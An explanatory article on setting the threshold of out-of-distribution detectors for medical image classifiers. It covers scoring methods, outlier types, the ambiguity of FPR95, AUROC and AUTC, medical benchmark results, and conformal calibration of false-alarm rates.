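# Choosing the threshold of an out-of-distribution detector in medical imaging

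## What an outlier detector does and what its threshold decides

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks the images entering a medical image classifier. It scores each image by how much it differs from the classifier's training images, flags those that score above a threshold, and lets the rest through. This check is useful because a classifier returns an answer for every file it receives, even if the file is unrelated to its task.

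Suppose a hospital runs a classifier that looks for lung disease on chest X-rays. A patient has both chest and knee X-rays taken, someone mixes up the labels, and the classifier receives the knee image tagged as a chest X-ray. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting*. Similar mix-ups happen in practice. In *VinDr-CXR*, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) report that they collected more than 100,000 raw chest X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals and found "a significant amount of outliers" among them. Some showed other body parts because of mismatched tags in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. Others were children's scans, side views or poor-quality images. The team filtered out the outliers with a small neural network, and ten human readers then found more that it had missed.

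Wollek and colleagues retrained CheXnet, a well-known chest X-ray model, and fed it X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts from three public collections. It assigned lung disease to all of them. If a hospital uses the classifier to sort its reading queue, a knee X-ray with a confident false finding can move ahead of a chest X-ray that shows a collapsed lung. Eye clinics face the same problem. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, notes that photographs of the outer eye and even chest X-rays can end up in software meant for retinal images, and that the software may still output a probability of disease.

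### From image to flag

Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of the field, write the detector as a rule with two parts, a score s(x) for image x and a threshold τ:

flag x if s(x) > τ; otherwise let x through.

A person then takes over the flagged image and responds according to what went wrong. If a knee image was mistagged, staff can correct the tag and send the image where it belongs. A blurred scan may need repeating. A radiologist should read an image that shows a disease the classifier was not trained to recognize.

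The score ranks images from most ordinary to most unusual, and the detector flags those above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces flags and manual work, but more outliers reach the classifier. The threshold doesn't change the ranking, so if the score rates an image of a rare disease as less unusual than a routine chest X-ray, any threshold low enough to flag the disease also flags the routine image.

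### Five scores

Most outlier scores use values computed inside the classifier. A neural network first converts an image into a long list of numbers, called features. From these it computes one raw output, called a logit, for each disease class. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

The oldest of the five scores is 1 minus the highest of those probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability. A higher score means a more unusual image. If the classifier gives the most likely class a probability of 0.55, the image scores 0.45, whereas a probability of 0.99 gives a score of 0.01. This score can miss outliers because neural networks often give them high probabilities too.

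Energy works on the logits directly. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), who study ship recognition in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, give the formula

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp fₖ(x),

where fₖ(x) is the logit of class k. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits and loses their overall level. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 10, but the energies are about −2.1 and −12.1, so the first image counts as the more unusual one.

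The Mahalanobis distance leaves the outputs aside and measures how far the image's features x lie from the average training features μ:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies in training and how the features vary together. Dividing by it, in effect, puts distances on a common scale. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 10 in a feature that typically varies by 10 counts the same as a deviation of 1 in a feature that typically varies by 1. For a classifier, the usual version computes one average per class and takes the distance to the nearest average. The method assumes the features of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, which they may not.

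A nearest-neighbour distance doesn't need that assumption. The detector stores the features of the training images and scores a new image by its distance to the k-th closest of them, where the developer chooses k. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) found that this method worked far better than the Mahalanobis distance on the raw features of networks that outline the liver.

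Evidential uncertainty requires changing how the classifier is trained. The network outputs an amount of evidence, zero or more, for each class instead of a probability, and an image with little evidence for any class counts as unusual. With K classes, a common score is K divided by the sum of (evidence + 1) over the classes. For three classes, the score is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the evidence totals 27. Hong and colleagues point out that the network learns uncertainty only from ordinary images, and what it learns from the difficult ones may not carry over to outliers.

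From here on, a higher score always means a more unusual image. Many papers use the opposite convention, and their results have been converted to match.

### Three kinds of outlier

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, sort outliers by where something went wrong between patient and classifier. An image may be unrelated to the task, like the knee image. It may show the right body part but be prepared incorrectly, with blur, poor contrast, the wrong view or a changed acquisition protocol. Or it may be a good image of a disease that the training set did not contain. This last kind is hard to detect, and on chest X-rays none of the methods they tested recognised it reliably better than chance.

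Other authors use different names for roughly the same division. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 14 medical datasets, uses the terms far outliers, near outliers and covariate-shifted images. The survey by Hong and colleagues uses a third set of terms.

| Kind of outlier | Examples in the chest X-ray test of Cao and colleagues | Term in Gutbrod and colleagues | Term in Hong and colleagues |
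|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image | Photographs, symbols and text, X-rays of bones | Far outlier | Contextual shift |
| Wrongly prepared image | Side views, children's chest X-rays | Covariate-shifted image | Covariate shift |
| Unseen disease | Enlarged heart, nodule, mass, collapsed lung | Near outlier | Semantic shift |

The columns do not match perfectly. Hong and colleagues classify brain CT scans given to a classifier trained on MRI as a contextual shift, because the imaging technique has changed, whereas Gutbrod and colleagues list them as near outliers.

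The middle row is the hardest case when setting a threshold. A scan from an unfamiliar scanner shows the same anatomy and the same diseases, and the classifier may handle it well. The later version of OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark for everyday photographs, counts covariate-shifted images as ordinary, so a detector that flags them makes a mistake. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag them. They argue that medical training sets are often too small for a model to cope with every scanner, and that flagging an unfamiliar scan can then do more good than hoping the model generalises. Flagging the same scan is therefore a false alarm under the first rule and a success under the second, so a published error rate means little unless the reader knows which rule the study used.

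### Unusual images and failed predictions

Woodland and colleagues call an image an outlier if the model fails on it, a definition common in safety-critical work, whereas so far the word has meant an image unlike the training data. Their networks outline the liver on MRI and CT scans, and a scan counts as an outlier if the Dice overlap between the computed and reference outlines is below 95%. Dice overlap is twice the area or volume the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas or volumes. When a network had fewer than two scans above 95%, Woodland and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 80%, which they consider clinically acceptable, though contours at 95% are unlikely to need any editing.

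The two definitions often pick out the same images. In earlier work that Woodland and colleagues cite, clinicians accepted 96% of a network's liver outlines, and the two scans on which it did poorly contained fluid in the abdomen and a stent, which were absent from its training data. But the definitions can also disagree. A classifier may read a low-contrast X-ray correctly even though the image is unusual, and it may err on an image typical of its training set because two diseases look alike. Hong and colleagues stress this difference between uncertainty and unfamiliarity, since high uncertainty can come from an unfamiliar image or from diseases that are hard to tell apart.

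Defining an outlier as an image the model fails on is closer to what a clinic worries about. Woodland and colleagues are concerned about automation bias, where clinicians who see good outlines day after day may stop checking them closely, so they want a warning to reach clinicians when the network has probably failed. But this definition requires someone to supply the correct outline for every image used to judge the detector. It also ties the outliers to one model. Woodland and colleagues sort their test scans separately for each network, so a scan can be ordinary for one and an outlier for another, and a hospital that updates its model has to sort the scans again. Below, "outlier" means an image the model was not built for, unless a study uses a different definition.

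### Measuring the errors

A detector can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate.

- The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary images that the detector flags. In a department that takes 400 ordinary chest X-rays a day, a rate of 5% means about 20 unnecessary manual checks.
- The miss rate is the share of outliers that the detector lets through. If 50 outliers arrive and the detector flags 30, the miss rate is 40%.

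The false-alarm rate and the miss rate both depend on the threshold. Raising it never increases the false-alarm rate and never reduces the miss rate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks outliers above ordinary images, without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary image, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. In the test by Wollek and colleagues, CheXnet without a detector had an AUROC of 0.5, while a version of the energy score averaged 0.724 over the three collections and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.982. The outliers in this test were all unrelated images, which are the easy kind to detect.

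A detector with a good AUROC still needs a well-chosen threshold. The VUNO study reports an AUROC of 1.000 for separating retinal images from other images, but one of its configurations still misclassified 1.5% of the images from outside sources at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

FPR95, short for "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate", measures one error rate while the other is fixed at 5%. In most OOD papers, the threshold lets 95% of ordinary images through, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images it also lets through.

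### What "positive" means in FPR95

The meaning of FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, depends on which class is called positive, and papers differ on this. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, call ordinary images positive, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). A false positive is then an outlier taken for an ordinary image, which a hospital would call a miss. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that learn by trial and error, calls anomalies positive. Its threshold catches 95% of the anomalies, and its FPR95 is the share of clean samples above that threshold, which is a false-alarm rate. Woodland and colleagues also count outliers as positive but fix the detection rate at 90%.

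An invented example shows how much can depend on the threshold. Suppose the scores of ordinary images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of outliers follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2.

| What the threshold holds at 95% | Threshold | What FPR95 then reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images let through | 1.64 | Miss rate of 25% |
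| Outliers flagged | −0.29 | False-alarm rate of 61% |

Both rows describe the same detector, which has an AUROC of 0.91. The ambiguity does not affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves AUROC unchanged.

Becktor and colleagues found papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions of FPR95 without saying so. The wording can be confused even within one paper. Gutbrod and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, then define the metric as the false-positive rate when 95% of ordinary images are correctly classified. By that definition the rate would always be 5%, so the figure they report has to be the miss rate. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), correctly describes FPR95 as the share of outliers taken for ordinary images, but then calls it a sign of the model's "propensity for false alarms", which are ordinary images flagged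 as outliers.

From here on, FPR95 means the miss rate at the threshold that lets 95% of ordinary images through. The reverse quantity, the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers, is written out in full.

### Four sets of images

All of these rates are estimates from a finite set of images, and they can mislead if the same images serve several purposes. A clean design uses four separate sets. Developers use the training set to fit the classifier and to compute any averages or stored features that the score needs. They use the development set to compare scores and choose settings, such as the k of the nearest-neighbour distance, and the calibration set only to set the threshold. Once the threshold is final, they use the test set for the first time to estimate the error rates they report.

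Many studies divide their data into three parts. Cao and colleagues use training, validation and test parts and set the threshold on the validation part, and Hong and colleagues describe using the validation set to choose the threshold and the other settings together. This requires fewer images, but it tends to make the detector look better than it is. If a team tries forty settings and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the validation images, part of that setting's advantage is luck with those images, and that luck also affects a threshold set on them. Training images are a worse choice. The classifier has adapted to them, so they tend to score as more ordinary than new images of the same kind, and a threshold that flags 5% of them will usually flag more than 5% of new patients' images.

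The sets should also have no patients in common, a rule that Wollek and colleagues follow, because two X-rays of one person resemble each other more than X-rays of two different people. Wollek and colleagues also advise developers to remove wrongly tagged and badly taken images with caution, and to use them in training and validation. Nguyen and colleagues had good reason to remove such images before they published their collection, but testing a detector only on the cleaned data doesn't show how it handles the files that the two hospitals really produced.

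## How moving the threshold trades false alarms for missed outliers

Take a detector for chest X-rays whose scores on ordinary images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. X-rays showing a disease that was absent from training score a little higher, with a mean of 1, and X-rays of the wrong body part score much higher, with a mean of 4. Both kinds of outlier also have a standard deviation of 1. These are invented numbers, chosen because they make the error rates easy to compute. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and m is the mean score of the outliers, then at threshold τ

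false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(τ) and miss rate = Φ(τ − m).

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 400 ordinary X-rays | Unseen disease missed | Wrong body part missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 40 | 61% | 0.3% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 20 | 74% | 0.9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 4 | 91% | 4.7% |

A threshold that catches nearly all X-rays of the wrong body part can still miss most X-rays with an unseen disease. At 1.645, the detector flags 99 of 100 knee and hand X-rays, but only 26 of 100 X-rays with the unseen disease. For a department with 400 ordinary X-rays a day, raising the threshold from 1.28 to 2.33 means 36 fewer manual checks daily. The detector still catches about 95% of the wrong body parts, but the share of unseen-disease X-rays it catches falls from 39% to 9%.

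The price of a small increase in the threshold depends on where the threshold already is. For each percentage point of false alarms removed, the miss rate rises by about

exp(mτ − m²/2)

percentage points, which is the height of the outliers' bell curve at τ divided by the height of the ordinary images' curve. At 1.645 this comes to 3.1 points for the unseen disease and 0.24 for the wrong body part. At 2.33 it comes to 6.2 and 3.7, so by then even the easy outliers have become expensive.

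The department can also start with the share of outliers it wants to catch and calculate the threshold from that. To catch 95% of the X-rays with the unseen disease, it would have to lower the threshold to −0.645, and the detector would then flag 74% of ordinary X-rays, or 296 of the 400. To catch 95% of the X-rays of the wrong body part, it would need a threshold of 2.355, which would produce about 4 false alarms a day.

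### Why AUROC does not choose a threshold

With these distributions, AUROC equals Φ(m/√2), which is 0.76 for the unseen disease and 0.998 for the wrong body part. Both values are the same in every row of the table. AUROC can help a team compare detectors, but it does not measure how many false alarms the team can tolerate.

AUROC doesn't determine the miss rate at a given false-alarm rate. Suppose another detector scores ordinary images in the same way but gives the unseen disease more widely spread scores, with a mean of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 2. Its AUROC is also 0.76. At a threshold of 1.645, where both detectors have a false-alarm rate of 5%, the new one misses 51% of the unseen disease and the original misses 74%. At −0.645, where both have a false-alarm rate of 74%, the new one misses 13% and the original misses 5%. The new detector is therefore better for a department that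 can tolerate 5% false alarms, while the original is better for one that could tolerate 74%.

Mixing several kinds of outlier in one test set makes AUROC even harder to interpret. If nine in ten test outliers are images of the wrong body part and one in ten shows the unseen disease, the original detector has an overall AUROC of 0.97, but at a threshold of 1.645 it misses three quarters of the images that show the unseen disease.

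### Plotting both errors against the threshold

A plot of both error rates against the threshold is a better aid for choosing the threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) recommend this plot in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. As the threshold rises, the false-alarm rate falls and the miss rate rises. In the worked example, the two curves for the unseen disease cross at a threshold of 0.5, where both error rates are 31%. For the wrong body part, they cross at 2, where both are 2.3%.

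A low crossing point means some threshold keeps both error rates low. The slopes on either side matter too, because they determine how many errors a slightly wrong threshold adds. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulate nine detectors in three groups, with the same AUROC to four decimals within each group. In the group with perfect AUROC, one detector leaves a wide gap between the scores of ordinary images and outliers, and any threshold in the gap works. Another leaves almost no gap, so a small mistake in the threshold produces many errors. Most people would rather deploy the detector with the wide gap, but AUROC is the same for both.

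They condense the plot into a single number, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1,

AUTC = (area under the false-alarm curve + area under the miss curve) / 2.

Lower is better. A detector that gives every ordinary image 0 and every outlier 1 has an AUTC of 0, and one that scores both groups alike has 0.5. The two areas turn out to be simple averages. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the mean score of the ordinary images, and the area under the miss curve equals 1 minus the mean score of the outliers. So

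AUTC = (1 + mean ordinary score − mean outlier score) / 2.

AUTC therefore depends only on the distance between two averages, not on how much the scores overlap. This can lead to a bad choice of detector, as the paper's own results show. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compare two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes. ODIN adjusts the softmax probabilities of an existing network, while SNGP changes the network so that its uncertainty reflects distance from the training data. With photographs from tiny ImageNet as outliers, SNGP has the better AUTC, 0.26 against 0.34. But when both detectors raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, SNGP misses 14.1% of the outliers and ODIN only 4.3%.

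Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list three limits of their own:

- AUTC rewards scores close to 0 and 1, which is undesirable if a team wants the score to be an honest probability that the image is an outlier.
- It weighs false alarms and misses equally. They suggest reporting the two areas separately or weighting them.
- It changes when someone rescales the scores. If all ordinary images score 0.2 and all outliers 0.4, AUTC is 0.40. Squaring every score raises it to 0.44, although the ranking is the same and a squared threshold flags exactly the same images.

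Mahalanobis distances and energies don't naturally lie between 0 and 1, so a developer has to rescale them to compute AUTC, and the result then depends partly on the rescaling. The plot is more useful than AUTC for setting a threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting AUTC alongside both error rates at a fixed threshold.

### One threshold for every outlier

Results for ODIN, an old detector, show the trade-off on everyday photographs rather than medical images. One threshold was set to give 5% false alarms. Another was set where the rates of false alarms and missed outliers were equal for CIFAR-100, a set of outlier images reserved for choosing the threshold, and it gave 19.6% false alarms.

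| Outliers | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 19.6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny ImageNet (objects) | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 50.9% | 17.0% |

Accepting about 15 more false alarms per 100 ordinary images cut the miss rate by 34 percentage points on SVHN but by less than 4 points on tiny ImageNet. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how common outliers are and how harmful each kind of error is.

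Many benchmarks treat each outlier dataset as a separate task that can have its own threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that nobody can do this in practice. A hospital has to set the threshold before it knows whether the next unusual image will show a knee or an unseen disease.

In the worked example, a researcher who used the crossing point for each kind of outlier would report errors of 31% for the unseen disease, at a threshold of 0.5, and 2.3% for the wrong body part, at a threshold of 2. A hospital using a single threshold can't get both results. At 2 it would miss 84% of the unseen disease, and at 0.5 it would flag 123 of its 400 ordinary X-rays. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore ask researchers to set one threshold, using either ordinary images or outliers that don't appear in the final test, and to keep it for every outlier dataset.

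FPR95 in its usual sense meets the requirement of using the same threshold for every outlier dataset, since that threshold depends only on the ordinary images. The reverse quantity, the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers, needs a separate threshold for each outlier dataset.

Newer results on industrial photographs also show that the effect of a stricter threshold depends on the type of outlier. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, reports one error rate with the other held at 5% and then at 1%. For GRAM, a detector that checks how features vary together inside the network, moving from the 5% limit to the 1% limit raised the other error rate from 35.7% to 54.6% on near outliers and from 19.8% to 36.9% on far ones, but left it at zero on completely unrelated images.

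### What the medical benchmarks show

OpenMIBOOD, the collection by Gutbrod and colleagues, has three benchmarks. Each comes with its own classifier and its own ordinary images.

| Benchmark | What the classifier recognises | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG | Dividing cells, lookalikes and background in breast cancer tissue | Other tumours, from people and dogs | Cervical cells in another stain, breast cells drawn with a needle |
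| PhaKIR | Instruments in gallbladder surgery | Other instruments, bowel surgery, robotic surgery on pigs | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
| OASIS-3 | Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition on brain MRI | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans of the head | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors that work on a finished classifier without retraining it. Their FPR95 figures are false-alarm rates at thresholds that catch 95% of the outliers, although, as noted earlier, their definition only makes sense for miss rates. On OASIS-3, every printed figure is a whole multiple of 1/181 (8.29%, for example, is 15 of 181), and 181 is the number of ordinary test scans, so the figures must be fractions of ordinary scans, not of outliers. The other two benchmarks follow the same pattern with 251 and 427 ordinary images.

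The table lists these false-alarm rates for four of the detectors. MDSEns combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, while the plain Mahalanobis detector uses only the layer just before the outputs. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how far an image's features extend in directions where ordinary images hardly vary.

| Outliers, 95% of them caught | MDSEns | ViM | Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax |
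|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDOG, near | 25% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| MIDOG, far | 0% | 47% | 37% | 63% |
| PhaKIR, near | 11% | 55% | 57% | 96% |
| PhaKIR, far | 4% | 94% | 90% | 96% |
| OASIS-3, near | 0% | 7% | 13% | 87% |
| OASIS-3, far | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54% |

With the threshold set to catch 95% of near outliers, MDSEns flags 12% of ordinary images, ViM 49% and maximum softmax 92%, averaged over the three benchmarks. The median of the 24 detectors is about 81%. A clinic using a typical detector would therefore have to check four of every five ordinary images by hand, which defeats the purpose of having a detector.

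Maximum softmax performs so badly partly because a classifier can be more confident about outliers than about the images it was built for. The PhaKIR classifier gave an average probability of 79% when it recognised a grasping instrument in ordinary frames, and 94% when it gave the same answer for the robotic surgery videos, which contain different instruments. To catch 95% of those outliers, the detector has to flag every ordinary frame.

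The lead of MDSEns is also smaller than it first appears. Gutbrod and colleagues used example outliers to help choose its layer weights, and they warn that its results may be misleading. Most of the near outliers in MIDOG differ from the ordinary images in scanner or staining as well as in tumour type, and on each of those sets MDSEns needs a false-alarm rate of 2% or less. The rate rises to 84% and 87% on the two sets that share the ordinary images' institution, scanner and staining protocol and differ only in tumour type. These two results are the relevant ones for a hospital worried about unseen diseases on its own scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the detector relies heavily on changes in how the images were made.

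They also show the false-alarm rate under a single threshold. The 25% in the table averages seven false-alarm rates, each at a threshold fitted to one set of near outliers. To catch at least 95% of every set, a laboratory has to use the lowest of the seven thresholds, and MDSEns then flags 87% of the ordinary images. This is a medical example of the problem that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to.

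Far outliers aren't always easier to catch than near ones. On PhaKIR, ViM needs a false-alarm rate of 55% to catch near outliers and 94% to catch far ones (images of bowel polyps and cataract surgery). Even MDSEns would have to flag every ordinary PhaKIR frame to catch 95% of the frames with moderate surgical smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the smoke often lies away from the instrument, in parts of the image that the classifier has learned to ignore.

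The good results are uncertain because they come from few ordinary test images. Zero false alarms among 181 brain scans is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.6%, at 95% confidence and if the scans are independent. On PhaKIR, all 427 ordinary test frames come from the video of one operation, so they provide little evidence of how the false-alarm rate varies between patients.

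### Newer results on the same benchmarks

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 23 detectors, including a new one called PRISM, on all three medical benchmarks. PRISM, which needs no example outliers, joins features from early and late layers into one long list and finds the 512 directions in which the ordinary training images vary most. Its score multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part outside them.

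PRISM's AUROC averaged 0.949 over the three benchmarks, against 0.835 for the plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.984 for MDSEns. These averages include a group of very unusual images that Krumpl and colleagues added, such as everyday photographs and textures, so they aren't comparable with the averages that Gutbrod and colleagues reported. PRISM's FPR95 averaged 21.1%. The part of its score that measures only what lies outside the 512 directions did slightly better alone, with an FPR95 of 17.2% and an AUROC of 0.957.

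Those percentages could be either miss rates or false-alarm rates. Krumpl and colleagues describe a threshold that keeps 95% of ordinary images, which would make the percentages miss rates. But they ran the tests on software that incorporates OpenMIBOOD, whose published figures are false-alarm rates. The 21% is an average over easy and hard outliers, so a hospital can't assume the same error rate for an unseen disease.

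Krumpl and colleagues also examined why MDSEns does so well on medical images. When they refitted its layer weights with one outlier dataset at a time, early layers mattered most for MIDOG, middle layers for PhaKIR and late layers for everyday photographs. On ImageNet photographs, MDSEns had an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than chance. A hospital could probably benefit from MDSEns if it had outliers similar to those it will meet later, but it would have little reason to expect the same performance on other kinds.

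Two other papers, *ReMaD* (2026) and *CLASP* (2026), use the same seven sets of near outliers from MIDOG. *CLASP* reports an average that gives each set equal weight, and it tests on 513 ordinary images, whereas Gutbrod and colleagues used 251. Anyone choosing a threshold from such results needs a separate value for each set, especially for the two in which only the tumour type changes.

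## Setting the threshold from ordinary images alone

The most common way to set a threshold uses only ordinary images. The developer runs the detector on a calibration set of these images and puts the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. With 400 calibration images, the threshold is the 380th-lowest score, and 20 images score above it. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, for a detector that screens microscope slides of tissue, and they call it standard practice. They explain that developers usually work from ordinary images only because nobody can anticipate every kind of outlier a model may encounter.

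If future ordinary images are like the calibration images, about 5% of them will score above the threshold and cause false alarms. A hospital using this rule can therefore roughly predict how much manual work the detector will create. But it can't estimate the miss rate, because that depends on the scores of outliers, and the calibration set contains none. In the previous section's example, the threshold for 5% false alarms misses 74% of the X-rays with an unseen disease but only 0.9% of those of the wrong body part.

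The 95% figure is a convention, and a 5% false-alarm rate isn't inherently right for chest X-rays. In particle physics, *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) applies the same kind of rule with a target of 1%. A hospital can instead choose the rate based on how many images its staff can check. If a department takes 400 ordinary X-rays a day and can check 10 of them by hand, it can handle a false-alarm rate of 2.5% and should use the 97.5th percentile.

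### How many calibration images are enough

The calibration set is a sample, so its 95th percentile differs from the 95th percentile of all the ordinary images the hospital will ever take. With n independent calibration images and a target false-alarm rate α, the standard error of the true false-alarm rate is about

√(α(1 − α)/n).

At a 5% target, the standard error of the false-alarm rate is 2.2 percentage points with 100 images, 1.1 points with 400 and 0.4 points with 3,000. Halving the error takes four times as many images. A threshold set on 100 images could easily produce false alarms on 3% or 7% of ordinary images.

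The same formula limits what a test set can show. Gupta and Monga (2026), in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, report that their outlier check had a false-alarm rate of 2% and caught every outlier. They tested it on 50 ordinary MRI scans and 50 outliers, so the 2% is a single scan. An exact 95% confidence interval for one in 50 runs from 0.05% to about 11%, which in a department that takes 400 ordinary scans a day could mean anything from one false alarm every five days to more than 40 a day. Catching all 50 outliers is also consistent with a true miss rate of up to 7%, and these outliers were photographs, X-rays and non-medical images, which are easy to detect. Gupta and Monga acknowledge that the test is small and lacks harder cases such as brain CT and corrupted scans.

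The reported figures are also inconsistent. The first stage of the check rejects colour images, and the second examines whatever passes. The first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 6%, or 3 of the 50 ordinary scans. The second stage can add flags but can't remove them, so the two together should have flagged at least 3 ordinary scans, not 1. Treating ordinary scans as the positive class doesn't resolve the inconsistency, because the second stage alone would then accept 49 of the 50 ordinary scans while both stages together accept all 50.

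Gupta and Monga chose their cutoffs on validation data (a Mahalanobis distance above 80, for example) without aiming for a particular false-alarm rate, so the 2% wasn't a target either. With a percentile rule, they would at least have stated the rate they wanted, though 50 scans would still be too few to confirm it.

### The conformal version of the rule

The plain percentile rule gives slightly too many false alarms when the calibration set is small. With 100 calibration images, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new ordinary image is equally likely to fall into any of 101 positions among those 100 scores, and six of them lie above the threshold. The average false-alarm rate is therefore 6/101, or 5.9%. With 20 calibration images, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%.

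Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn ranks into statistical guarantees, corrects this. For outlier detection, it replaces the raw score of a new image with a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

The detector flags the image if p is at most α. A small p-value means that few calibration images look as unusual as the new one.

With 99 calibration images and a target of 5%, the detector flags any image with a p-value of 0.05 or lower. A knee X-ray that scores higher than all 99 calibration images has a p-value of 1/100, so the detector flags it. It also flags an image with four calibration scores above its own, because the p-value is 5/100. An image with five scores above its own has a p-value of 6/100 and passes. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest calibration score, and the detector flags anything above it. In general,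 for n calibration images and a target of α, the threshold is the calibration score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up and counting from the lowest score, which is position 95 in this example.

To see why this gives 5%, put a new ordinary image together with the 99 calibration images. If all 100 come from the same source in no particular order, the new image is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The detector flags it only if it ranks among the top five, which happens 5% of the time. (Ties can only lower this figure.)

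The argument holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the detector is poor. A detector that assigned random scores would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would miss 95% of outliers.

The argument requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent random draws from one group of patients are exchangeable. X-rays from last winter and this summer may not be, if the hospital has changed a scanner or its patients have changed. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* deals with the same problem in measurements taken weeks apart. It assumes exchangeability and tests that assumption by measuring the false-alarm rate on later data known to be clean.

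### What the guarantee covers

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over calibration sets. If many hospitals each draw 99 images and set a threshold with the conformal rule, their false-alarm rates will average 5%, but about 44% of the hospitals will have a rate above 5%, and about one in 20 will have a rate above 9%. Each hospital has only one calibration set, so a hospital with a 9% rate will keep it until someone resets the threshold. At that rate, a department with 400 ordinary X-rays a day gets about 36 false alarms a day instead of 20.

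The spread has an exact form if the images are independent and the scores have no ties. The threshold is the ℓ-th highest calibration score, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. The true false-alarm rate then follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, which has mean ℓ/(n + 1). Bates and colleagues take this result from earlier work. For 99 images and a 5% target, the distribution is Beta(5, 95).

A hospital that wants to control more than the average false-alarm rate can use the same distribution to pick a stricter threshold. It sets the threshold at a calibration score high enough that the true false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% for at least 95% of possible calibration sets. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a method of this kind, called the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm. The table compares the two thresholds at a 5% target.

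| Calibration images | Conformal threshold | Middle 90% of true false-alarm rates | Stricter threshold | Average false-alarm rate with the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5th-highest score | 2.0% to 9.0% | 2nd-highest score | 2.0% |
| 400 | 20th-highest score | 3.3% to 6.9% | 13th-highest score | 3.2% |
| 3,000 | 150th-highest score | 4.4% to 5.7% | 131st-highest score | 4.4% |

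The stricter threshold detects less of the unseen disease, especially when the calibration set is small. In the worked example, a false-alarm rate of 2% corresponds to a threshold of about 2.05, which misses 85% of the unseen disease instead of 74%. With 3,000 calibration images, the extra confidence reduces detections very little.

Both rules need a minimum number of calibration images. With n images, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the detector cannot flag anything unless n is at least 1/α − 1, where α is the target. This is 19 images for a 5% target, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. At the minimum, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The stricter rule needs at least 59 images for a 5% target.

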